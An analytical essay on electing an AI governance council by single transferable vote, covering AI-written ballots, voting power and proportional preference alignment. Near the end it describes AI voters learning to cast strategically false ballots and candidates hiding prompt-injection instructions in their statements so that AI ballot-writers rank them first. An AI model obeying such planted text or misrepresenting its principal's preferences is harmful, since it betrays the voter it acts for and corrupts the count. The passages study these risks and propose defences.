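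The open-weight developers might then ask for an electorate of their own. The council could give two seats to the 45 large developers, one to the 22 open-weight developers and one to the 33 voters from civil society and the auditors. Extra ballots in one electorate could then no longer take a seat from another. But the large developers would have one seat for every 22.5 voters, while civil society and the auditors would have one for 33, and their smaller share would be hard to justify.

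If the council adjusted the seats to match membership, groups could again gain seats by enrolling subsidiaries. If it kept the seats fixed, someone would have to decide how many seats each group deserved without relying on a head count. Under IAPMO's *Regulations Governing Committee Projects*, the committee rules of a plumbing standards organisation, a standards council makes this kind of decision. It chooses committee members to balance interests and can decide that new kinds of interest need representation. If an AI body did the same, its electorate would be harder to pad, but whoever appointed its standards council would have a large say in how many seats each group could win.

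## Ballots written by AI systems

Even if each principal has only one ballot, that ballot may not reflect what the principal wants. A busy charity or start-up might well let an AI system rank the candidates, and officials counting the ballots could not tell whether it had ranked them as the principal wanted.

### Whose preferences the ballot expresses

*From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) describes two standards for judging a ballot that an AI system casts for a principal. A delegate votes as the principal would have voted. A trustee votes in the principal's best interests, even if the principal would have chosen differently. Researchers mostly test AI systems as delegates, because they can compare the result with the principal's own answers. A trustee's ballot is harder to check, since a wise ballot and a bad one may both differ from what the principal wanted. The proportionality guarantee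 is meant to reflect what voters want, so the delegate standard suits it better.

An AI adviser leaves the decision to a human voter, who represents themselves. The adviser succeeds if the voter's ballot suits them better than the one they would have cast alone.

An AI system that votes on its own preferences represents no one else. The rule of one ballot per principal is meant to exclude such votes, but a system can still cast them unnoticed if its principal gives it too little guidance. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked eight leading models how they would vote in 48 Swiss referendums. Grok voted yes in three and Mistral in eight, while none of the others differed significantly from an even split. A charity that gave no instructions could therefore get a very different vote depending on which company's model it used.

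### How closely AI ballots match people's own

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison of votes by people and language models, using models that are now long out of date. In an online experiment, 180 students in Zurich had voted on 24 possible city projects. GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 then cast 180 votes each on the same list, with four types of ballot. The students' collective ranking of the projects hardly depended on the type of ballot. The average correlation between rankings from different ballot types was 0.81 for the students, 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for LLaMA-2, where 1 means identical rankings. LLaMA-2 was least consistent when it had to rank projects, as STV requires.

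The researchers then gave each AI voter a description of one student's district and interests. The overlap between GPT-4's ballots and the students' own rose from 0.18 to 0.30. If each ballot names five projects, that is an increase from about one and a half shared projects to just over two. But GPT-4 followed the descriptions too closely, favouring each student's district and interests more than the students themselves did, perhaps because many students also cared about the rest of the city.

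Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025), in *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, tested how well AI models could predict the way 710 politicians voted across 47 votes. They gave each model the politician's party, country and other basic facts, along with anonymised speeches from the debate. The best model scored 0.793 out of 1 on a measure of accuracy weighted by how common each kind of vote was. Always guessing a vote in favour, the most common kind, would have scored 0.666.

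The model was most accurate for the centre-left, liberal and green groups and least accurate for those at the edges of the political spectrum. It almost never predicted abstentions, which made up about 6% of the real votes. An average accuracy that sounds acceptable could therefore hide many errors about the minorities that STV is supposed to protect.

The wording of the information also affected the votes. When Kreutner and colleagues gave the same model no politician to imitate, it supported 43 of the 47 proposals. After they replaced the speeches with versions that argued the opposite side, it supported 32. Whoever writes the candidates' descriptions for an AI system could influence its ballots in the same way.

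AI systems predict a person's choices more accurately when they know what that person has chosen before. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from Brazilian volunteers who had compared random pairs of policies from the two main candidates' programmes in the 2022 presidential election. Six models were trained on some of the choices and then predicted the rest. They were more accurate than a rule that assumed left-wing voters always chose Lula's policies and right-wing voters always chose Bolsonaro's, so an AI system can sometimes detect when a voter agrees with the other side. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), which proposes that AI systems vote on shareholders' behalf, also cites evidence that personal information makes predictions more accurate and less biased.

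A newer and larger test was less encouraging. In *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive* (2026), models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Ministral 3 families stood in for 1,991 adults, each of whom had made 20 decisions about policy proposals. Across 27 combinations of model and settings, the models' choices matched the person's own in only 51% to 57% of cases. The models also made people look much more alike than they were. The combination with the most matches preserved just 39.4% of the separation between different people's preferences. The strongest commercial models might do better.

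### How much accuracy a group needs

Errors in ballots written by AI systems affect an STV count only if they don't cancel out. If a system swapped two people's ballots, it would misrepresent both of them, but the count would be the same. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) distinguishes individual fidelity, the share of people whose AI vote matches their own, from how well the AI votes reproduce the whole group's result.

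The open-weight developers on the example council have 22 votes and the quota is 21, so they would lose their guaranteed seat if an AI system wrongly ranked someone above O1 on two of their ballots. If the system had a 5% chance of making this mistake on each ballot, independently of the others, the group would keep its guarantee about 70% of the time. With a 10% chance, that would fall to about 34%. O1 could still win without the guarantee, but would depend on other groups' votes.

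Real errors are unlikely to be independent if the principals all use the same system. A system that misunderstands what open-weight developers want could make the same mistake on most of their ballots.

### Advice to people who cast their own votes

AI advice can be biased, although leaving the final decision to a person should catch some errors. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) gave Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 German federal election. The views covered taxes and spending, immigration and climate change, along with how important each issue was to the voter. Gemini recommended a party to each person. Atkinson and Saproza compared this recommendation with the person's actual vote and with the party that a simple formula found closest to the person's views, according to political experts.

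Gemini's choice matched the formula's for just under 70% of voters. For just over half, it recommended a party closer to their views than the one they had voted for, and for about 12% it recommended one further away. People with little interest in politics gained the most. This would be an advantage in an election for an AI council, where voters might know very little about the candidates.

But Gemini advised 29% of the voters to support the far-right AfD, compared with about 19% under the formula and 15% who had voted for it. It recommended the far-left party Die Linke to under 2%, compared with 5% under the formula. Atkinson and Saproza could not establish why, but they suggest that the AfD may appear more often in the model's training data.

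Most of the differences were between parties on the same side of politics. For example, people whom the formula matched with Die Linke mostly got advice to vote for the centre-left SPD. Such errors would matter less under STV, because a voter who ranked the SPD first and Die Linke second would still belong to the solid coalition for the two parties together. But Die Linke could lose its own claim to a seat, as civil society did on the example council when six of its voters ranked the auditor above C1.

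### The order of the candidates

People's own ballots are not perfect records of their preferences either. Irish ballot papers list candidates alphabetically. In *Ballot Order Effects*, Regan (2012) studied 4,807 candidacies at the 11 Irish general elections from 1977 to 2011. After allowing for party, constituency and incumbency, Regan found that being first on the paper added 1.16 percentage points to a candidate's share of first preferences. The effect appeared only in constituencies with four or five seats. The highest remaining name on the paper also received about 1.2 percentage points more of each batch of transferred votes.

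On the example council, 1.16% of first preferences is about one vote. If that vote moved from C1 to C2, the two civil society candidates would tie with 12 first preferences each. Civil society would still win its seat, but chance might decide who took it.

Other Irish evidence is mixed. *Position effects under STV* examined the 2002 Irish and 2003 Maltese elections and found no relationship between alphabetical position and votes among candidates of the same party. *Confused or competent* (Curtice and Marsh, 2014) found that 51% of Irish voters surveyed after the 2002 election had a first choice who was listed above their second choice on the ballot paper, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The Scottish figure in 2007 was 60%. An effect as small as the one Regan found could easily go undetected in one election but be detectable across 11. Regan found the effect among Fianna Fáil's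 candidates but not among Fine Gael's.

In *Ballot paper design*, Reidy and Buckley (2015) described a 2009 experiment on local elections that used replica ballots. They found that candidates at the top had some advantage and those in the middle did worst. They recommended varying the order so that every candidate appeared in every position equally often. The Irish Times (2024) reported that Ireland's Electoral Commission planned to study how ballot papers list names.

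AI systems can react to order in less predictable ways. When Yang and colleagues reversed the list of projects, LLaMA-2's new collective ranking correlated at −0.2 with its original one, so the two were almost unrelated. GPT-4 was steadier, but reversing the projects' identification numbers moved some of its least popular projects up the ranking. Neither model simply favoured the top of the list. Each ballot came with a plausible explanation, and the researchers could see the problem only when they added up the votes.

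*Anchor-proofness in Voting with Ranked Ballots* (2026) assumes that voters always report their favourite correctly but that the order in which candidates are listed can influence the rest of their ranking. It proves that the only voting rules immune to this influence are those that use first choices alone. STV uses lower choices to transfer votes, so it cannot avoid the influence entirely.

A council could, however, give each voter a list in a different random order. An AI system could also rank the candidates several times, with the list in a different order each time, and combine the results into one ballot, which few human voters would have the patience to do. This would remove most of the effect of order, but not a model's tendency to favour a particular kind of candidate.

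### How alike different models' answers are

Principals who use different companies' models may still get similar ballots. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* also gave 19 models the policy questionnaire from Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice website. On average, two models agreed on 92.3% of the questions, while two politicians from the same party agreed on 88.6%.

The models differ, though. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six models' positions on 107 proposals from the 2026 Swedish election campaign. Grok's positions had an average correlation of only 0.627 with the other models' and were much more favourable to strict policies on immigration and crime.

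Studies of open-ended writing also find strong similarities, though the scores can look more striking than they are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that, across 42 models, answers to the same prompt had an average similarity in meaning of 0.821, where 1 means identical. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objected that even answers with quite different ideas score about 0.70 to 0.72, because they share a topic, a language and a style.

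*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found an average similarity of 0.857 between answers from the same model and 0.750 between answers from different models. Most pairs of models were more alike than the average pair of people, who scored about 0.66. Changing models therefore adds some variety, but probably less than asking another person would.

### What uniform ballots would do to the guarantee

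None of these studies ran an STV count, so their implications for solid coalitions have to be inferred. If AI systems write ballots that are more alike than people's, solid coalitions should be larger and the proportionality guarantee should determine more seats. But some of those coalitions would reflect how a model groups the candidates rather than what the principals have in common.

According to Curtice and Marsh, only 45% of Irish voters whose favourite party had several candidates ranked all of them above everyone else. At that rate, a group on the example council would need 47 supporters to produce a solid coalition of 21. If an AI system always ranked the candidates from a principal's own sector first, 21 supporters would be enough.

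AI ballots might also be longer, because ranking another candidate takes a system almost no effort. In Curtice and Marsh's survey, 6% of Irish voters gave only one preference. But AI systems do not always select as many options as a ballot allows. When Yang and colleagues let voters approve any number of projects, GPT-4 typically chose five, while some students approved all 24. The uniformity of AI ballots would probably matter more than their length, since completing the truncated ballots from Scottish elections made coalitions only slightly larger.

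The six voters who ranked C2 first, A1 second and C1 third gave A1 the last seat. Suppose each instead tells its AI system only that it is a campaigning organisation and likes C2 best. The system assumes that a campaigner would prefer another campaigner and puts C1 second. All 24 civil society voters now form a solid coalition for C1 and C2, which guarantees them a seat, and C1 wins it. The six voters preferred A1 to C1, though someone who wanted civil society to have a member might welcome the result.

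A model's tendencies can also create a coalition across groups. Most of the models in the Swiss study agreed most often with parties in or near the political centre, so a model might well favour an auditor as a neutral choice. In the original example, suppose four open-weight developers and eight civil society voters give vague instructions, and the AI system puts A1 first on all 12 ballots. C1 and C2 would then each lose four of the civil society ballots.

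| | L1 | L2 | O1 | C1 | C2 | A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real first preferences | 30 | 15 | 22 | 13 | 11 | 9 |
| First preferences on the AI ballots | 30 | 15 | 18 | 9 | 7 | 21 |
| After the large developers' surpluses | 21 | 21 | 18 | 12 | 7 | 21 |
| After C2 drops out | 21 | 21 | 18 | 19 | – | 21 |

The 12 ballots and the nine auditors' votes give A1 exactly one quota, which guarantees it a seat. C1 beats O1 to the last seat by one vote. The open-weight developers lose their only member, although all 22 of them wanted O1 most. The count meets the proportionality guarantee, and nothing on the ballots would reveal the problem.

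This depends on how much each system knows about its principal. The Brazilian results suggest that a system with a record of someone's choices can capture views that cross party lines. Such a system could even make ballots more varied by helping people who would otherwise rank only one or two names. The six civil society voters would need to answer only one more question, whether they preferred A1 or C1. A council could require AI systems to ask about such comparisons and to have principals approve the final ranking, although some principals would probably approve it without reading it.

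### Whether AI voters could manipulate the count

An AI system that can write a faithful ballot may also be able to find a false one that gets a better result for the voter it acts for. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to find such ballots in elections with one winner, three to six candidates and five to 21 voters. Each network acted for one voter. It knew that voter's preferences but had only partial information about the other voters' preferences, such as which candidate would win each head-to-head contest.

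The networks easily learned to manipulate the points-based Borda count but had much more trouble with instant runoff, the single-seat form of STV. In elections with six candidates, they could not manipulate instant runoff profitably when given only the first-preference totals.

But instant runoff resisted manipulation largely because the networks lacked information. A voter who knew every other ballot and could test every possible ranking would often have gained by submitting a false ranking. Even a network that knew only who would win under honest voting could get 30% to 40% of that voter's average gain. Holliday and colleagues also found that networks could learn to manipulate Nanson's method, another rule for ranked ballots, even though computer scientists have proved that manipulating it is hard in the worst case.

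Those networks were much simpler than language models. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for language models. The test gives a model a set of preferences, everyone else's ballots and the voting rule. A separate program tries every possible ballot, so the researchers know whether a false ballot would produce a result the model prefers and whether the model has found one. The paper reports baselines from that program but no results for language models, and all five voting rules it covers elect a single winner. Nobody seems to have published a test of language models trying to manipulate STV with several seats.

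With so few candidates, a computer can feasibly work out how to vote strategically in a small council election. The main obstacles are that voters don't know how others will vote and find it hard to coordinate, and AI systems could reduce both. If many principals use the same public model and have published their views on AI policy, an opponent could run that model to predict their ballots. A group's shared system could also divide its members' first preferences evenly between two candidates, whereas Irish parties have to persuade voters to follow instructions.

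Strategy matters most for seats that no coalition is guaranteed to win. More uniform ballots would leave fewer of those seats, so the uniformity that could make AI ballots less faithful might also make STV harder to manipulate.

A shared system can also harm the group it is meant to help. O1 lost the seat after only four open-weight developers, thinking O1 was sure to win it, ranked A1 first. Human voters might disagree about whether to take that risk, but AI systems with the same information could all make the same choice. Holliday and colleagues leave open what happens when every voter votes strategically.

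Candidates could try to influence the AI systems through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read. A candidate's statement might, for example, tell the system to rank that candidate first. Gudiño-Rosero studied such attacks on AI systems that summarise a group's views, using data from a British experiment in public deliberation, and found that their success depended on the balance of opinion and the style of argument. If half the voters used the same system, one successful statement could change dozens of ballots. Gudiño-Rosero proposes defences that include using software to detect such attacks and converting people's opinions into a fixed format. A council could similarly have candidates answer multiple-choice questions, though voters would then learn less about them.

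## From seats to decisions about an AI system

With accurate ballots and a fair count, civil society wins one of the four seats on the example council, but the influence that seat gives it depends on how the council makes decisions. The large developers have two members, L1 and L2, the open-weight developers have one, O1, and civil society has one, C1. Under majority rule, a proposal needs three of the four votes, so a tie changes nothing.

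### Voting power

A group's voting power is the share of cases in which its votes decide the outcome. The usual measure, the Banzhaf index, treats every combination of votes as equally likely (*Computing Power Indices in Weighted Majority Games with Formal Power Series*, 2025). If each group's members vote together, the example council has eight combinations.

| Large developers (2) | Open-weight (1) | Civil society (1) | Result | Groups that could change it |
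|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes | Large developers |
| Yes | Yes | No | Passes | Large developers, open-weight |
| Yes | No | Yes | Passes | Large developers, civil society |
| Yes | No | No | Fails | Open-weight, civil society |
| No | Yes | Yes | Fails | Large developers |
| No | Yes | No | Fails | Large developers |
| No | No | Yes | Fails | Large developers |
| No | No | No | Fails | None |

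The large developers are decisive in six of the eight cases (75%), and each of the other two groups is decisive in two (25%). These figures add up to more than 100% because two groups can be decisive in the same case. Researchers often rescale them to add up to 100%, as *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) does for the International Monetary Fund's Board of Governors. On that scale, the large developers have 60% of the power and the others have 20% each.

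The large developers therefore have 60% of the power with 45% of the voters. They also have a veto, because O1 and C1 cannot reach three votes without them. O1 and C1 can block the large developers only by voting together.

The large developers could win three of the four seats by adding 39 ballots and a third candidate, and they would then decide everything. The remaining member would have a vote but no voting power. According to Numbers and Shapes' *Voting power*, Luxembourg was in this position in the early European Economic Community. It had one vote of 17, and a resolution needed 12, so its vote could change the result only if the other countries cast exactly 11 votes in favor. That was impossible because each of them had two or four votes, which always added up to an even number.

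Procedural rules can matter as much as seats. Suppose the chair of the example council has a second vote to break ties. If L1 is the chair, the large developers win every vote with their two seats. If C1 is the chair, any two groups can pass a proposal against the third, so each group has a third of the power. Adding a fifth seat for the auditor, A1, would also end the large developers' veto, since the other three members could outvote them. The large developers would then have 50% of the power.

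The index assumes that every alliance is equally likely, but some groups rarely agree. *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes* (2022) gives an example in which three voters have three, two and one votes, and a proposal needs four. If the first two refuse to cooperate, the second has no power, and the third has more power than the second despite having fewer votes. Similarly, if the large developers and civil society never voted together, only an alliance of the large developers and O1 could pass anything. C1 would have no voting power but could still ask questions, see documents and tell the public what the council is doing.

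### Why a proportional council can make one-sided decisions

STV shares out seats, but the council then settles one rule at a time. If L1, L2 and O1 agree on ten proposals in a row and C1 opposes them, C1 loses all ten. Bachmann and colleagues describe a standard of fairness over time that would rule this out. Under this standard, a group that makes up a certain percentage of the stakeholders should be able to influence at least that percentage of decisions. Civil society, with 24 of the 100 voters, should be able to influence at least 24% of them.

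There is still a good argument for majority rule. Qiu proves that on yes-or-no issues, following the majority in a large enough sample satisfies nearly as many people as possible, averaged over the issues. But that average doesn't show whether the same people lose every time.

A proportional committee may not satisfy the most voters. Skowron (2016), in *What Do We Elect Committees For?*, judged committees by how often their decisions matched what voters wanted. In one example, voters are split equally between left-wing, centrist and right-wing camps. The left and right want opposite things on two issues, while centrists care only about a third issue, on which left-wing and right-wing members vote at random. A committee with one member from each camp satisfies left-wing and right-wing voters half the time and centrists three-quarters of the time. A committee of three centrists also satisfies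 the left and right half the time, because centrists vote at random on the first two issues, but it satisfies centrists every time. On average, the all-centrist committee satisfies voters 67% of the time, compared with 58% for the proportional one.

Skowron considered this a special case and ran simulations with 500 voters spread evenly from left to right and committees of 51. The Chamberlin–Courant rule, which is designed to give every voter at least one member they like, satisfied about as many voters as choosing the candidates with the highest scores. It also spread the satisfaction more evenly, whereas choosing the highest scorers favoured centrist voters. With rankings from real datasets, Chamberlin–Courant did better on both counts.

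These results support representative committees, but Skowron did not test STV. The simulated members also decided each issue separately, without standing alliances like the one between L1, L2 and O1. In a small council, such an alliance could shut out a minority for a whole term.

Skowron also found that if a committee must be unanimous to act, and voters care only about stopping proposals, the best committee gives as many voters as possible at least one member they approve of. A campaign group that mainly wants to prevent harmful uses of AI would then need only one seat, because each member can veto a proposal.

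### Protecting groups that keep losing

Requiring a larger majority is the most obvious protection, but it can have unexpected effects on a small council. A two-thirds rule would change nothing on the example council, because a majority already needs three of the four votes. Unanimity would give each group a veto and a third of the power, but it would reduce the number of vote combinations that pass a proposal from three of the eight to one. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) notes that power depends on the threshold as well as on each voter's weight. If A1 joined and proposals needed four votes out of five, each group's power would match its share of the seats exactly, but the large developers would regain their veto.

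High voting thresholds favour whoever is content with the status quo. If developers may release a model unless the council objects, a unanimity rule lets a single large-developer member keep a dangerous model on the market. If every release needs the council's unanimous approval, C1 alone could block them all. If any two members could suspend a model, O1 and C1 could act without the large developers, but L1 and L2 could suspend a competitor's model.

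Some bodies give vetoes to named groups. Voters elect the Northern Ireland Assembly by STV, and any 30 of its members can sign a petition that forces a special vote, according to the Electoral Reform Society. The proposal then needs support from both unionists and nationalists, and members who belong to neither group don't count towards this support. The Irish Times' *Legal challenge to Stormont's 'designation' system could help debate on reform* calls votes for these members' parties "second class" and estimates that such votes would make up about a fifth of the total at one election.

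An AI council that gave separate vetoes to developers and civil society would have the same difficulty with an auditor. It would also lose one of STV's main advantages, that nobody has to define the groups in advance. Giving a veto to any member, or any two members, would avoid this.

The right to put a proposal to a vote can give a member more influence than a vote does. Suppose the council has no rule on publishing audit findings, and all four members would prefer any rule to none. C1 wants full publication, while L1 and L2 want a summary. If the council votes on a single proposal that nobody may amend, full publication passes when C1 makes the proposal and the summary passes when L1 does. The council could guarantee each member one or two such proposals a year. More would take up the council's time and might encourage members to force votes just for show.

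Members can also trade votes. C1 might support the large developers on licensing in return for their support on publication. Each side would get what it cares about most, but the deal would hurt the open-weight developers, who oppose licensing. C1 also has few possible partners, because C1 and O1 together can block a proposal but cannot pass one.

Storable votes let a minority sometimes win without a partner. Casella, whose work Skowron cites, designed them for committees that make a series of decisions. Members can save a vote from one decision and use it on a later one. By sitting out three proposals, C1 can cast four votes on the next and outvote the other three members if they cast one each. But they can save votes too, so members have to guess when their opponents will use theirs. A chair could also delay the item C1 cares about until C1 has used up its votes.

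### Training preferences directly into a model

Developers could skip representatives and train a model on everyone's preferences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback already does this in a way, but Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that it can ignore large minorities. If 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the method in its pure form produces a model that always gives that answer. So does a newer alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model whose answers no competing model can beat on average.

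Kim and colleagues propose population-proportional alignment, which aims to make a model give each answer about as often as people rank it first. But training data usually record only which of two answers someone preferred, and populations with different first choices can produce identical comparisons. The method therefore estimates the largest share of people who could have ranked each answer first.

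Suppose a user asks a model how developers should release powerful AI systems, and the example council's 100 voters rank three possible answers.

| Voters | Group | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | Large developers | Under licence, after an audit, freely |
| 33 | Civil society and auditors | After an audit, under licence, freely |
| 22 | Open-weight developers | Freely, after an audit, under licence |

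The method sees only the totals for each pair of answers. Since 45 people prefer a licence to an audit, at most 45 can have a licence as their first choice. In general, the limit for an answer is its support in its worst comparison:

limit for answer i = the smallest share of people who prefer i to any one other answer

The limits are 45 for a licence, 55 for an audit and 22 for free release, which add up to 122. Dividing each limit by the total gives the model's probabilities.

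| | Licence | Audit | Free release |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 45% | 33% | 22% |
| Standard methods | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Population-proportional alignment | 37% | 45% | 18% |

The result is only roughly proportional, but each answer gets at least 82% of its share of first choices. The model's developers can calculate this minimum (100 ÷ 122) without knowing anyone's full ranking.

Kim and colleagues prove that the method has four properties:

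- **Monotonicity:** ranking an answer higher never makes the model less likely to give it.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers one answer to another, the model gives the preferred answer at least as often.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** each answer's probability is at least a certain fraction of its share of first choices. The fraction depends on the preferences.
- **Population-bounded manipulability:** a group that misreports its preferences cannot raise its favourite's probability beyond the midpoint between the group's own share and 100%.

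In the example, the large developers can gain by falsely ranking an audit last. Doing so lowers the limit for an audit from 55 to 33 and raises the probability of the licence answer from 37% to 45%. They cannot raise it above 45%, which is their true share.

No method can satisfy the proportionality requirement and also always choose an answer that beats every other in a majority vote. Kim and colleagues therefore include a setting that moves the model gradually from one aim to the other. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The standard methods recommended films that people preferred to a random choice about 78% of the time, but gave some people's favourites no chance of being recommended. At the most proportional setting, the 78% fell to 60%, but every favourite got at least about 49% of its share.

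The results for language models are more mixed. Kim and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on invented preferences about colours. The worst-treated favourite got about 9% of its share, compared with none under a standard method, but the model's success rate against its original version fell from 86% to 62%. In a test of writing styles, the worst-treated group's share rose from 38% to 50% with almost no drop in the success rate. In a test of expertise levels, it rose only from 13% to 14%. GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons in the last two tests, so those tests provide little evidence of how well the method would represent real people.

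*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can match a population's overall distribution of answers while misrepresenting particular groups, and that developers must specify whose preferences count. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) warns that copying the distribution on moral questions may amplify existing biases. If a fifth of people hold a prejudice, a proportional model would express it in a fifth of its answers, which is undesirable.

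Another approach uses something like a committee inside the AI system. Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, study how to reduce many people's rankings to a few representative ones, which could each guide a separate model or act together as a jury. They prove that a version of the proportionality guarantee for solid coalitions can always be met. But it isn't always possible to preserve, for every pair of options, the share of people who prefer one to the other.

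Their guarantee uses the Hare threshold, so four representative rankings for the 100 voters might include none for the 22 open-weight developers. If the four rankings then decided each answer by majority vote, the AI system would have the same problem as the council.

### Which decisions groups can share

Population-proportional alignment affects only how a model answers. Bachmann and colleagues argue that collective control has to cover the whole process, from whether anyone should build a system to how it behaves in use. A developer could build a model for a use that most people oppose, even if it trained the model on a perfectly proportional set of preferences. Bachmann and colleagues match the decisions in this process to different kinds of voting problem, only some of which allow each group to have a share.

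| Decision | Possible method | Can groups have shares? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to allow a use | Yes-or-no vote | No |
| What safety score a system needs | Median of people's answers | No |
| What mix of data to train on | Divide the total among types of data | Yes |
| Which technical design to use | Choose one winner | No |
| Which principles to train on | Choose several winners | Partly |

Proportionality isn't always the right aim, for example when a council has to set a single safety limit. Suppose 33 voters would tolerate one serious error in 100 tests, 45 would tolerate four and 22 would tolerate five. The median is four, and the 33 strictest voters can't lower it by pretending to want zero, as they could if the council used the average. The median is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't give each group a share of the outcome in proportion to its size.

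Budgets are easier to divide. If the council had 100 days of auditing to allocate, each group could decide how to use a share of the days proportional to its number of voters. The auditors would get nine days, even though they have no seat. The rules would have to require this split, because L1, L2 and O1 could otherwise vote to spend all 100 days on their own priorities.

People can also avoid a common decision by using different models or settings. Conitzer and colleagues compare this to a group of friends who cannot agree on a restaurant and split up for dinner. Developers could form the groups in advance, for instance by country, or collect everyone's preferences first and see which groups emerge. The second option is closer to STV, where the ballots also determine the groups.

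Giving groups separate AI systems has drawbacks. A government may need one system for all its citizens, and systems with different goals could conflict. Personal settings can also go too far. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists as unsolved the problem of protecting minority values without personalising too much or making particular groups easier to manipulate.

Whether separate systems are acceptable depends mainly on who bears the consequences. A school and a law firm can use chatbots with different styles without affecting anyone else. A model that helps people carry out cyberattacks endangers everyone, including people who chose a safer one. Whether to publish such a model's weights is therefore a yes-or-no decision that everybody has to share.

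A lottery could make that decision proportional on paper, giving the model a 22% chance of release if 22% of voters wanted to publish it. The council could also let groups take turns deciding. Either method might be fair for choosing a conference venue, but neither makes sense when one mistake could cause serious and permanent harm. Proportional seats can ensure that the council hears the objections and can examine the evidence, but it must still either release the model or withhold it.

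Proportionality is thus a sensible aim for budgets, training data, sets of principles, the range of views a model presents on contested questions, and long series of minor decisions with similar stakes. It is a poor guide to decisions about dangerous releases and minimum safety standards, which should depend more on the strength of the evidence than on which group is due to have its preference met.

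### Whether preferences are the right thing to combine

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to the idea of aligning AI with combined preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they argue that people form preferences from their values and reasons, and that preferences change with context. A recorded preference is therefore evidence of what someone cares about, but it isn't necessarily what an AI system should pursue.

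For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that could write copyrighted stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this measures enjoyment, not whether users think such a model would be right. Copyright holders might deserve a veto, even if they are a tiny minority. Similarly, if most of the people who label harmful content don't notice a particular form of discrimination, a model that learns from their labels won't avoid it. Making the model proportional would help only to the extent that the data includes people who do notice it.

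Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that stakeholders negotiate standards suited to each system's role, such as traffic rules for a self-driving car. They expect people to agree on such standards more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome. People who cannot agree could run separate systems, provided these do little harm to others.

This objection is stronger against training preferences into a model than against electing a council. Voters in an STV election rank people they trust, and those people can then negotiate. Suppose C1 joins the council wanting developers to publish every audit finding immediately. An auditor explains that some findings describe security flaws that attackers could exploit before anyone fixes them. C1 might then accept a 90-day delay for those findings and ask for a firm deadline in return. A model trained on C1's original preference would not reflect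 what C1 learned from the auditor.

But deliberation may not happen even when it is possible, and it may not be fair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want standards that AI developers can justify to every stakeholder, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. On the example council, the large developers need to persuade only one other member, so once O1 agrees with them, they don't need to answer C1's arguments. A rule that members must publish their reasons and respond to written objections would put some pressure on them to do so, but it would also slow decisions.

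Representatives may also change their minds for bad reasons. C1 could come to rely on the developers for information, or hope to work for one of them later, and civil society voters could do little about it until the next election. They could then elect someone else, and the new council could revise most of its predecessor's rules, but it could not take back a model whose weights people had already downloaded.
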